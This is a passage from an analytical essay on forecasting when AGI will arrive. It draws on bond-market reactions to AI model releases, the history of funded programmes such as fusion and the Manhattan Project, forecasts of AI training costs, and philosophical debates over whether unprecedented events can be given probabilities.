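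Chow and colleagues discuss other exceptions. If people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. New products could have a similar effect, because even very rich people would want more money if there were always something new worth buying. Neither exception applies to the risk of extinction, which should still raise rates.

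Interest rates also depend on how the gains from AI are distributed. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that households which are richer when AI arrives will control more of the automated labour. Households therefore compete to save beforehand, and interest rates rise substantially. But in Maresca's 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the real rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In that model AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, and those who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer.

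Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make those profits worth less today. Extinction would make shares worthless. The company that builds AGI might also be privately owned, promise to limit its profits or have them taken by a government. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer to use bond prices, which growth and extinction push in the same direction.

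### Bond yields when new AI models come out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it may help to look at how rates change when there is news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tracks US government bond yields around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

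Long-term bond yields fell around the releases of AI models, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if the news made investors expect faster growth. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

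To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured yields around those. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, random dates produced a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many kinds of bonds. Over 30 days, the figure was 13%. A second test, which shifted the yields forwards and backwards in time, gave 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one. The evidence is therefore reasonably good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, so many of the windows overlap, and the effect of each release is hard to isolate.

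The pattern is clearer when Andrews and Farboodi separate good news about AI progress from bad. They classify a release as good news if the median AGI date on Metaculus moved earlier around it (17 releases) and as bad news if the date moved later (13 releases). Yields fell significantly around good news but showed no clear change around bad news. The fall around good news remains if any single release is left out, but it loses statistical significance if certain pairs or trios are.

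Bad news surprisingly didn't raise yields, and Andrews and Farboodi suggest this is because the news wasn't really bad. The Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Nearly all of that change came in 2022 and 2023, because the probability was already above 95% by late 2023.

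#### Investors expect less growth

In the simplest model, which has one typical investor, falling yields mean that she expects to be poorer than she previously thought, or sees less chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in this model, each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of those extreme events by 0.098 percentage points. A change in the chance of extreme events cannot be the whole explanation, because it would affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally, and ordinary bonds gained more.

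Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to a fall of 1.5 percentage points in expected yearly growth. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress made investors that much gloomier about the economy. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren makes a similar point about an earlier version of the results, which implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 alone would have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged about 4.25%. Björkegren also finds that yields rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the reaction may depend on who stands to gain from a model.

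#### Government debt becomes safer

Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), draw the opposite conclusion from falling yields, arguing that good news about AI makes US government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises, but most government spending does not. By official estimates, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending such as pensions and health care. Faster growth would have the reverse effect and make the debt easier to repay.

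The article estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more, even after allowing for higher interest rates. If investors fully believed in the extra growth, yields on ordinary government bonds would fall by about 0.7 points. The article also gives 1.01 points for the same case, so the estimate is rough. In the earlier set of 17 releases it uses, ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. Using the 0.7-point estimate, that fall corresponds to a rise of about 0.013 points in expected yearly growth.

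The fiscal explanation requires investors to see some risk in US government debt. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) argues that they do, and that they now pay a smaller premium for its supposed safety. Five-year bond yields fell around the releases. If they fell because the debt had become safer, five-year insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper too, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price. This counts against the fiscal explanation, though it doesn't rule out a change in risks further ahead.

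AI might also help government finances less than Kung and colleagues assume. They acknowledge that Congress could give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, lists other possible costs, including higher pension spending as people live longer, support for displaced workers and an AI arms race.

#### Opposite conclusions from the same price

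Andrews and Farboodi discuss two further explanations. In Maresca's, the people who buy safe bonds lose out while the economy grows. The economist Ricardo Caballero argues instead that an AI boom enriches wealthy households, which save much of their gains, and that the extra savings push interest rates down.

| Explanation for lower yields after good AI news | Expected growth of the whole economy |
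|---|---|
| The typical investor expects to be poorer | Lower |
| Investors see less chance of extinction or unlimited abundance | Need not change |
| Bond buyers expect to lose out while others gain | Can be higher |
| Wealthy households gain and save more | Can be higher |
| Faster growth makes government debt safer | Higher |

When an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". The July 2026 version of the paper concludes that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Both versions report falling yields, but the later one puts more weight on the fact that bonds reacted to AI news and less on the direction they moved.

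A move in bond yields after an AI release suggests that investors think AI matters for the economy. It is less useful for forecasting when AGI will arrive, because the forecaster needs to know which way yields should move. Suppose she thinks that, if the fiscal explanation is right, yields fall after 60% of the releases that bring AGI closer and 20% of those that don't. If the Ramsey rule is right, they fall after 20% and 60% respectively. If she gives the two explanations equal weight, she expects yields to fall after 40% of releases, whether or not they bring AGI closer. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a fall in yields shouldn't change her forecast. Asking bond investors for their growth forecasts before and after a release would help her more than collecting more data on yields.

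## How well budgets have predicted earlier inventions

Governments have several times funded a technology that didn't exist yet and named a date for it. Fusion power is the most useful case for testing whether a budget can predict a date, because its planners gave different dates for different levels of funding.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. A reactor has to heat its fuel to about 100 million degrees and confine it long enough to get out more energy than went in. In 1976, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran federal energy research, set out five ways to do this in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. Each aimed at a demonstration reactor, a power station that companies could readily develop into a commercial one. The costs in the table are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 to the reactor's first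 operation.

| Plan | Funding policy | Demonstration reactor | Total cost, $ billion | Average per year, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Steady research | Perhaps never | – | – |
| II | Moderate growth | About 2005 | 16.2 | 580 |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 | 740 |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 | 920 |
| V | Everything that could usefully be spent | About 1990 | 20.1 | 1,550 |

Plans II to IV cost about the same in total, so the planners assumed that spending faster would shorten the work roughly in proportion. Plan V spends 68% more per year than plan IV and saves only about three years. In the notation of the race models, γ is around 1 across plans II to IV and 0.4 between plans IV and V.

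The planners attached no probabilities to these dates. For plan III, they described an optimistic path ending in 1995 and a pessimistic one ending in 2005.

### What the government spent

According to Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000), the administration chose a slower pace than plan III. Congress passed a law in 1980 that set 2000 as the target year for the demonstration reactor, but it never appropriated the money. The next table compares two of the plans with the actual magnetic fusion budgets in *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, converted to millions of 1978 dollars with the price index in that list.

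| Fiscal year | Plan II | Plan III | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 332 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 328 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 229 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 166 |
| 1998 | 683 | 654 | 105 |
| Total, 1978–1998 | 10,949 | 15,514 | 4,634 |

Actual spending began above plan II and fell below it in 1980. By 1998 the government had spent 30% of what plan III required and 42% of what plan II would have used by then. The demonstration reactor had not been built by 1998 and still hasn't been.

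This miss is very weak evidence about whether the planners were right, because their forecast was conditional on full funding, which the programme never received. With 30% of the money, it would almost certainly have had no reactor by 1998 whether plan III was sound or hopeless, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Whether more money would have been enough

Stephen Dean, who chaired the 1976 planning committee, notes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that the government never carried out the 1980 law. A contributor to Scientific American argued similarly that fusion had progressed about as fast as its resources allowed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026), the federal fusion energy budget was $790 million in 2025. That is about $200 million in 1978 dollars. If the budget had been that size every year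 since 1998, the total since 1978 would be about $10 billion, well short of what plan III called for.

The parts of the programme that were funded are better evidence, but less encouraging. Congress paid for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, expecting it to reach breakeven, the point where fusion releases as much power as the heating uses. (A tokamak holds the fuel in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field.) The reactor started in December 1982, about a year and a half later than ERDA had planned. Its best results in the 1990s were about a quarter of breakeven.

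ITER, an international tokamak fusion reactor under construction in France, has been delayed despite receiving a lot of money. The partners first expected to finish construction in 2016 for $10 billion. They now expect full operation in 2039, and the cost has roughly doubled.

ERDA estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, measured in working years. If the rest of the world kept spending twice as much as the United States, the world total from 1978 to 1998 was about $14 billion in 1978 dollars, not far below the cost of plan III. The comparison is crude because Europe, Japan and the United States each built a large tokamak, and nobody then paid for the more expensive next step. But it makes it harder to blame the American budget alone.

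Some critics thought the designs were wrong. Lidsky (1983) called the engineering problems of the usual fuel, deuterium and tritium, "probably insurmountable". Robert Hirsch, who started the 1976 planning process, later turned against the tokamak. *Fusion Research with a Future*, in Issues in Science and Technology, urged the American programme to abandon a "dead-end focus", and Hirsch wrote in a power-industry magazine that he hoped for something better from other designs. If these critics are right, plan III would have spent a great deal of money demonstrating the wrong design.

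The budgets fell partly for reasons unrelated to physics. The Department of Energy (1985) explained that the year-2000 goal dated from the energy crisis and had since become less urgent. But Rowberg finds that Congress treated the programme differently once members realized that a commercial plant was at least several decades away. Slow progress was therefore a cause of the funding cuts as well as a result of them.

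Underfunding is therefore enough to explain why there was no reactor in 1998. But full funding might not have produced one either, and the record of the machines that were built suggests any reactor would at least have been late.

### How the fusion date moved

| Forecast made in | By | Target | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Richard Post, physicist | Economically viable fusion | 1990 | 19 |
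| 1976 | ERDA, plan III | Demonstration reactor | 1998 | 22 |
| 1980 | Congress | Demonstration reactor | 2000 | 20 |
| 1984 | Department of Energy | Practical fusion power | 2024–2034 | 40–50 |
| 1990 | Federal advisory committee | Demonstration reactor | 2025 | 35 |
| 2025 | Most private fusion companies | Commercially viable plant | 2035 | 10 |

The forecasts were for different milestones, but the predicted wait for fusion grew as budgets fell and shrank once private money arrived. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990), which set the 2025 date, said its plan needed an immediate increase in funding. In 1995 a presidential panel still thought 2025 was reasonable if the money came. The American Institute of Physics reported that the department's plan called for $366 million in 1996, rising to $860 million within a few years. But Congress provided only $239 million that year, and the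 budget was $248 million in 2002.

Private investors put $9.8 billion into fusion in 2021–2025, up from $1.5 billion in the previous five years, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid*. The companies estimate that they need over $77 billion more to reach commercialization. Plan III would cost roughly $60 billion in today's money, so the estimated cost of finishing is now higher than the estimated cost of the whole job was in 1976. (The $77 billion covers many companies with different designs, and commercial plants rather than one demonstration.)

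The government still publishes target dates that don't match its budgets. In June 2026 the Department of Energy released a road map to commercial fusion within about a decade, while the administration was proposing to cut fusion funding by roughly $40 million (Marshall, 2026, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*).

One of the biggest advances came from outside the 1976 plan. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired lasers at a small target containing fusion fuel, and for the first time the reaction released more energy than the lasers had delivered. The facility's main purpose is to help maintain nuclear weapons, and in 1979 the GAO, the government's audit office, had agreed that laser fusion should be funded mainly for weapons until someone proved it feasible. A forecaster who followed only the magnetic fusion budget would have missed this advance.

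### Three other programmes

| Programme | Money | Promised date | Outcome | What was known at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About $500 million itemized in 1942, about $2 billion spent | First half of 1945 | Bomb tested in July 1945 | Fission and the chain reaction |
| US war on cancer | About $1.6 billion authorized for three years from 1971 | 1976 | No general cure | Little about what makes a cell cancerous |
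| Fifth Generation, Japan | About ¥54 billion ($400 million) | 1992 | Fast machines without the promised intelligence | How to build parallel computers, but not how to make them reason like people |
| Magnetic fusion, plan III | $15.5 billion planned, $4.6 billion spent by 1998 | 1998 | No reactor | The reaction itself, but not how to confine it at full scale |

The Manhattan Project is the standard example of buying an invention on schedule. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The first test took place about two weeks after the end of that period. The project cost four times the estimate, and it stayed on schedule only because the government kept paying. Researchers pursued several ways of making bomb material at once, so the project could continue if some failed. When the simplest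 design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944, they switched to another.

Bush also made his forecast late. Physicists had known about fission for four years, and two weeks earlier a team in Chicago had produced the first controlled chain reaction. The remaining work was enormously difficult, but physicists already knew a chain reaction was possible.

The war on cancer began much further from its goal. Congress resolved in 1970 that the country should conquer cancer by its bicentennial in 1976, and the National Cancer Act followed in December 1971. Researchers were still working out the basics in 1976, when Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and their colleagues reported that a cancer-causing gene in a virus came from a gene in normal cells. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.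 The funding produced a great deal of useful biology and cures for some cancers, but it missed the 1976 goal, and there is still no general cure.

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest of the three to today's AI. It ran from 1982 to 1992 and aimed to build computers that could reason, converse and translate. Its engineers built parallel machines that made over 100 million logical inferences per second, within their target range. But nobody knew how to get from fast inference to general reasoning, and building faster machines did not solve that problem. A forecaster could have predicted the project's computing power accurately and still been wrong to expect general reasoning to follow from it.

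In these cases, spending predicted the date fairly well once the main scientific doubt had been resolved, but poorly before then. Four programmes chosen for being famous can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a budget-based date for AGI deserves roughly as much confidence as the claim that existing methods will produce AGI.

### Why lists of inventions mislead

A longer list of past programmes is likely to overstate the success rate, because people remember programmes that worked. Suppose governments and firms start 100 ambitious programmes and 20 succeed. If historians record every success but only one failure in ten, the list contains 20 successes and 8 failures, and the success rate appears to be 71% instead of 20%. Abandoned programmes often leave no product, company or anniversary, so finding them takes deliberate work.

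Counting only completed inventions makes development look faster than it is. Suppose every project has a 1% chance of succeeding each year, so that the average wait is 100 years. After a century, 63% will have succeeded, taking 42 years on average. That average leaves out the slower projects, which haven't finished. Bilkic and colleagues cite an average development time of 50 years for 29 radical inventions, a sample that also includes only completed inventions.

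A good test would start from lists made in advance, such as every large programme that a government announced in a given decade with a budget and a target date. Davidson's proposal to use technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important would do this.

### Forecasts of gradual improvement

Forecasters have a much better record with technologies that already exist. They rely mostly on two simple rules. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Under the generalized form of Moore's law, it falls by a constant percentage each year.

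*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. For many past dates, it fitted each rule to the data up to then and compared the rule's predictions with actual costs over various horizons. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

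Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, and x grows exponentially at a rate g, then cost falls exponentially at a rate wg, as Moore's law predicts. So the test doesn't show that a sudden extra order for solar panels or chips would lower their cost as Wright's law predicts.

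Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew in a straight line with the horizon, by about 0.025 a year. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, went further and predicted how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a downward trend and applied this to 53 technologies. In the basic version, the expected squared error at a horizon of τ years is proportional to

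τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, an error that builds up every year. With m at 5, as in their main tests, the typical error grows as follows.

| Horizon | Typical error, relative to one year ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 |
| 5 years | 2.9 |
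| 10 years | 5 |
| 20 years | 9.1 |

The forecast errors at different horizons fitted the predicted distribution well, so a forecaster can say in advance how far to trust her forecast.

Success in forecasting technology costs doesn't carry over to forecasting the date of a single invention. The cost data sets include only technologies that already worked, because the others had no cost to record, and Farmer and Lafond kept only those that were clearly improving. Costs also fall through thousands of small changes whose surprises partly cancel out, whereas an invention happens once.

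Forecasters can use cost trends to predict the year when solar power will become cheaper than coal because both prices are known. The same methods can project computing power fairly well. The main difference with AGI is that forecasters still have to guess how much computing power it will need.

Fusion shows that knowing an invention's technical threshold may not be enough to predict when it will arrive. Physicists can calculate the temperature, density and confinement time that a fusion reaction needs. The 1995 panel noted that fusion power in experiments had grown 100-million-fold in twenty years and that ignition needed only a modest further advance. The growth was smooth, but it didn't measure other things a power station needs, such as materials that survive years of neutron bombardment, a supply of tritium and a competitive price. AI test scores could similarly leave out some of what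 AGI requires.

### Earlier booms in AI

AI has had two earlier funding booms, both followed by what researchers call an AI winter. In the first, from the 1950s to the early 1970s, governments paid for most of the work. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, which is close to a forecast of AGI by 1985. American agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation when a committee reported in 1966 that it was slower and worse than human translation, and most of that funding ended. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led to deep cuts in Britain.

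The second boom came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Companies spent heavily on them, and the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion over a decade, partly in response to the Fifth Generation project. The systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. The market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed in 1987.

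The implications of these episodes depend on whether money is treated as a cause of progress or a sign of it. If it is a cause, the earlier failures are almost no evidence about what today's spending can achieve, because the old budgets were tiny by comparison. The five largest spenders' capital expenditure in 2026 comes to about $2 billion a day, so they match the inflation-adjusted budget of the whole Strategic Computing Initiative in little more than a day.

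The old booms matter more when spending is treated as a sign that AGI is near. Well-informed people twice became excited enough about AI to fund it when AGI was decades away. This raises the estimated probability of a boom when AGI is not near, which lowers the likelihood ratio and makes a boom weaker evidence that AGI is close.

Forecasts that extend a spending curve can fail because funding can fall quickly. AI and fusion each lost a large fraction of their funding within a few years, AI because results disappointed and fusion partly because oil became cheap.

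### Railways and telecoms

Investors can also be right about a technology and still lose money. British investors funded so much railway construction in the 1840s that it reached about 7% of national income in 1847, nearly three times the five technology firms' 2026 spending as a share of American GDP. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. But the network roughly quadrupled in length during the 1840s, and the railways stayed in use after share prices fell.

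In the late 1990s, American telecoms firms laid fibre-optic cable in response to the widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Traffic was roughly doubling every year. WorldCom, one of the largest firms, went bankrupt in 2002, when most of the new fibre was still unused. The traffic eventually came, and later companies benefited from cheap capacity.

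A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence that AGI is far away, though it could still delay AGI by cutting off money for research. But the railway and fibre-optic booms are poor precedents for an invention, because their investors were betting on how many people would use something that already worked. The first intercity steam railway had opened in 1830, and fibre-optic cables had carried telephone calls since the 1970s. Much of today's capital spending is also a bet on demand for existing technology.

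### Forecasts of AI spending

Forecasters have had mixed results even in predicting AI spending, which should be the easier half of the problem. In "Biological Anchors", Cotra expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025, with slower growth after that. OpenAI's final training run for GPT-4.5, which used computing it bought in 2024, cost about $400 million by Epoch AI's estimate. Cotra's figure was about 2.5 times too high, which is a respectable result given that the largest run in 2020 cost about $4.6 million.

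Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament for four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and rewarded participants for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Participants forecast, among other things, how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Rose Hadshar and the institute later compared these forecasts with the assumptions in one of Epoch AI's models.

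| Source | Largest run | Actual cost relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median for 2024 | $35 million | 11 times |
| Experts, median for 2024 | $60 million | 7 times |
| Cotra, for 2025 | $1 billion | 0.4 times |
| Estimated cost of GPT-4.5 | $400 million | – |

The tournament's longer forecasts were further from the trend. The superforecasters' forecasts implied that spending on the largest training run would grow by 6% to 11% a year from 2024 to 2050, and the experts' forecasts implied 6% to 20%. At 11% a year, $35 million would reach $400 million around 2048. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4.5, the cost roughly tripled every year.

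The forecasters who gave low numbers had sensible reasons. One team observed that the cost of the largest runs had stayed around $10 million for several years. Another calculated that it would have reached at least $200 million by 2021 if an older trend had continued. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, a shortage of text to train on, and cheaper computing. Those who gave higher numbers mostly followed Cotra in asking what large companies could afford if AI proved valuable. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed that AI was valuable.

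No comparable estimate exists for the largest training run of 2026. OpenAI has committed $50 billion to computing this year. If it spent about 6% of that on one run, the same share as in 2024, the run would cost roughly $3 billion. But GPT-5 used less computing in training than GPT-4.5, so that share may well have fallen.

An error this large changes the forecast date substantially. Epoch AI's model gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI with its own inputs, 2052 with the experts' inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth explained the largest share of the difference, followed closely by slower progress in algorithms. Someone who relied on the superforecasters' budgets in 2022 should by now have switched to a much earlier date.

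The superforecasters might not have changed their own forecasts as much. With their inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy is at least 15% larger than in any earlier year. When asked directly, they gave 3.75%. With the experts' inputs, the model gave 65%, while the experts themselves gave 16%. Most of their scepticism was about what the computing would achieve, so a perfect forecast of the budget would not have changed it.

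## Whether an unprecedented invention can be given a probability

No AGI has been built before, so we can't use past cases to judge whether the superforecasters' 3.75% or the model's 53% is the better forecast. Several economists and philosophers have argued that no probability for such an event has a real basis. Others reply that anyone who has to act on the question relies on a probability, even if they don't state it.

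### Knight, Keynes and Popper

Knight sorted probabilities into three kinds. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the shape of the die. An insurer has to work out the chance of a fire by counting past fires in similar houses. For the third kind, which Knight called an estimate, there is no valid group of similar cases to count. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to invest heavily in extra capacity, which is close to what the cloud firms are doing now.

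Knight didn't think the boundary between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty was sharp. He wrote that nothing in our experience is absolutely unique, so people can always group an event with others if they are loose enough about what counts as similar. He also insisted that a manufacturer judges the probability of success, and separately judges how far to trust that judgement. He conceded that the distinction makes "no difference for conduct" when somebody faces one isolated case.

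The manufacturer cannot pool his risk over thousands of cases, as an insurer does. Investors in AI can't either, because there won't be thousands of separate inventions of AGI to bet on. This helps explain why they could make enormous profits or go bankrupt. Being unable to pool the risk doesn't show that they have no probability in mind, or that they would be wrong to use one.

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, saw "no scientific basis" for calculating probabilities about several matters, including the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. The economist John Kay, quoted in Tax Research UK's *Just suppose we could say I don't know* (2012), thinks events proved Keynes right. Keynes published his *Treatise on Probability* in 1921, and twenty years later Britain was fighting for its survival.

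The examples on Keynes's list differ in how much past data a forecaster can use. Copper has a long price history, so a forecaster can estimate a range from past twenty-year price changes, much as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs. AGI is more like the new invention, which has no such history. Keynes accepted that people have to act anyway, and that they behave as if they had multiplied every outcome by its probability.

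Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, developed the argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). One of their examples is President Obama's decision in 2011 to raid a house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been hiding. His advisers' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from 95% down to 40% or lower. Kay and King think such numbers gave a false impression of knowledge, and that a decision-maker does better to ask what is going on and look for a plan that holds up if he is wrong. But Obama could see from the estimates how much his advisers disagreed, and he didn't need to know who was right if the raid was worth attempting at 40%.

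*Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by rational methods. This second premise rests on the idea that we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. For example, someone who could fully describe the missing idea behind AGI would already have had it.

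Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but it doesn't obviously rule out predicting when somebody will make it. Davidson, for example, could estimate how often mathematicians settle open conjectures without being able to prove any of them himself. Popper acknowledged that his argument doesn't refute every kind of social prediction.

Popper's argument still has some force for AGI, because the date of a discovery depends partly on how hard it is to make, and that is difficult to judge without knowing what the discovery is. The argument is nearly irrelevant to someone who expects current designs to be enough, but it gives anyone who thinks two or three major ideas are missing a good reason to distrust any narrow range of dates.

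### The reference class problem

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a more practical objection. They accept that a unique event can in principle be given a probability. But to convince a sceptic, a forecaster has to count similar past cases, deduce the answer from a trusted theory, or point to her own track record. They argue that none of these methods works for estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction. Each method works somewhat better for forecasting the arrival of AGI.

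Counting past cases requires a reference class, the group of cases that a forecaster treats as similar. No class is uniquely correct. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. No country had done so before, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each class has its own success rate.

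Changing the data set might alter a car insurance risk estimate by 20%, whereas the reference classes Davidson considered for AGI give yearly starting chances from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50, a factor of 60. That is a serious weakness, but the problem is less severe than for extinction, because scientific fields have often tried to build ambitious things and sometimes succeeded. Even the highest starting chance gives only about 8% for the next ten years, so a much higher forecast has to rest on other evidence.

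Forecasters can sometimes deduce a well-founded probability for an event nobody has seen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one should occur. Researchers can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin world agriculture.

Threshold models of AGI have the same form as forecasts of asteroid impacts. Forecasters can measure and project the growth of computing power, as astronomers do with impacts, but no theory establishes how much computing power AGI requires. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual comparison with the brain far less reliable than the assumptions about asteroids. A tested law linking training compute to the share of human tasks a system can do would make AGI forecasts much more reliable.

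### Probability as degree of belief

An event without precedent can be given a probability if the probability measures how strongly the forecaster believes it will happen. The philosopher Frank Ramsey took this view of probability in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, and proposed measuring a person's belief by the bets they would accept. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same view independently. Critics of AGI forecasts usually assume instead that a probability has to come from counting past cases or from theory.

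Such beliefs still have to obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and a 70% chance of not arriving by then. She should be willing to pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it arrives and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her $1.10, but only one can pay out, so she is certain to lose 10 cents. To avoid a guaranteed loss, her probabilities for the two outcomes must add up to 100%.

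In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage extended the theory from bets to all choices. He proved that a person whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she assigned one probability to each event and a value to each outcome, then picked the option with the highest expected value. One condition is that, given any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Somebody who knows very little about an event might reasonably reject that condition.

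Consistency is also a low standard, since a forecaster who says 3% and one who says 60% can both be perfectly consistent. The theory of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage answers the objection that an AGI probability is meaningless, but it gives other people no reason to adopt any particular forecaster's probability.

Defenders of assigning a probability add that people already act as if they had one when they decide whether to prepare. Suppose a government can spend $5 billion on preparations that would prevent $100 billion of losses if AGI arrives within ten years, and would be useless otherwise. Preparing saves money on average if the probability of AGI in that period is above 5%. A government that declines because it doesn't know the probability makes the same choice as one that is sure it is below 5%.

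The inference is rough, since a government may decline for lack of money or votes. But writing the number down can reveal inconsistencies. If a ministry acts as if the chance were above 5% in one programme and below 1% in another, it should be able to explain why.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using such guesses, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify its policy to those who don't share its hunches. They also say that restricting AI development would probably raise the risk of extinction. A reader points out in a comment below their essay that their scepticism about forecasts should apply to that claim too.

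### What a track record can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Tetlock's research showed that some people achieve this on political and economic questions, most of which had answers within about a year. But in his earlier study, experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years ahead, as Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015).

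Predictions about AI have been no better. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 95 forecasts of AI timelines, which found that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier failed predictions. In 2022, the superforecasters also greatly underestimated what the largest training run would cost in 2024. One large error doesn't prove that they were poorly calibrated, but it is a reason not to assume that skill at forecasting elections carries over to AI.

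Questions about short periods can also hide errors that matter over a decade. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 3% chance each year and another gives it 6%. Both look sensible after a year without AGI, but over ten years their forecasts imply chances of 26% and 46%. Even ten years without AGI would favour the lower forecast by a ratio of only about 1.4 to 1.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that it is impractical to judge forecasters' skill at predicting very rare events from their scores. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart by their scores would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

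AGI within ten years is not that rare on most estimates, so far fewer results would be enough to tell which of two forecasters is better. Suppose one forecaster says 14% for every question of this kind and another says 42%. If 14% is right, the first forecaster would need about 20 answered questions to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. If 42% is right, the second would need about 35. It would be hard to find that many ten-year-old questions that concern similarly ambitious inventions and are independent of each other.

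Whether AGI arrives within the ten years would not settle which forecast was better. Its arrival would favour the 42% forecaster by 3 to 1, and its absence would favour the 14% forecaster by about 1.5 to 1.

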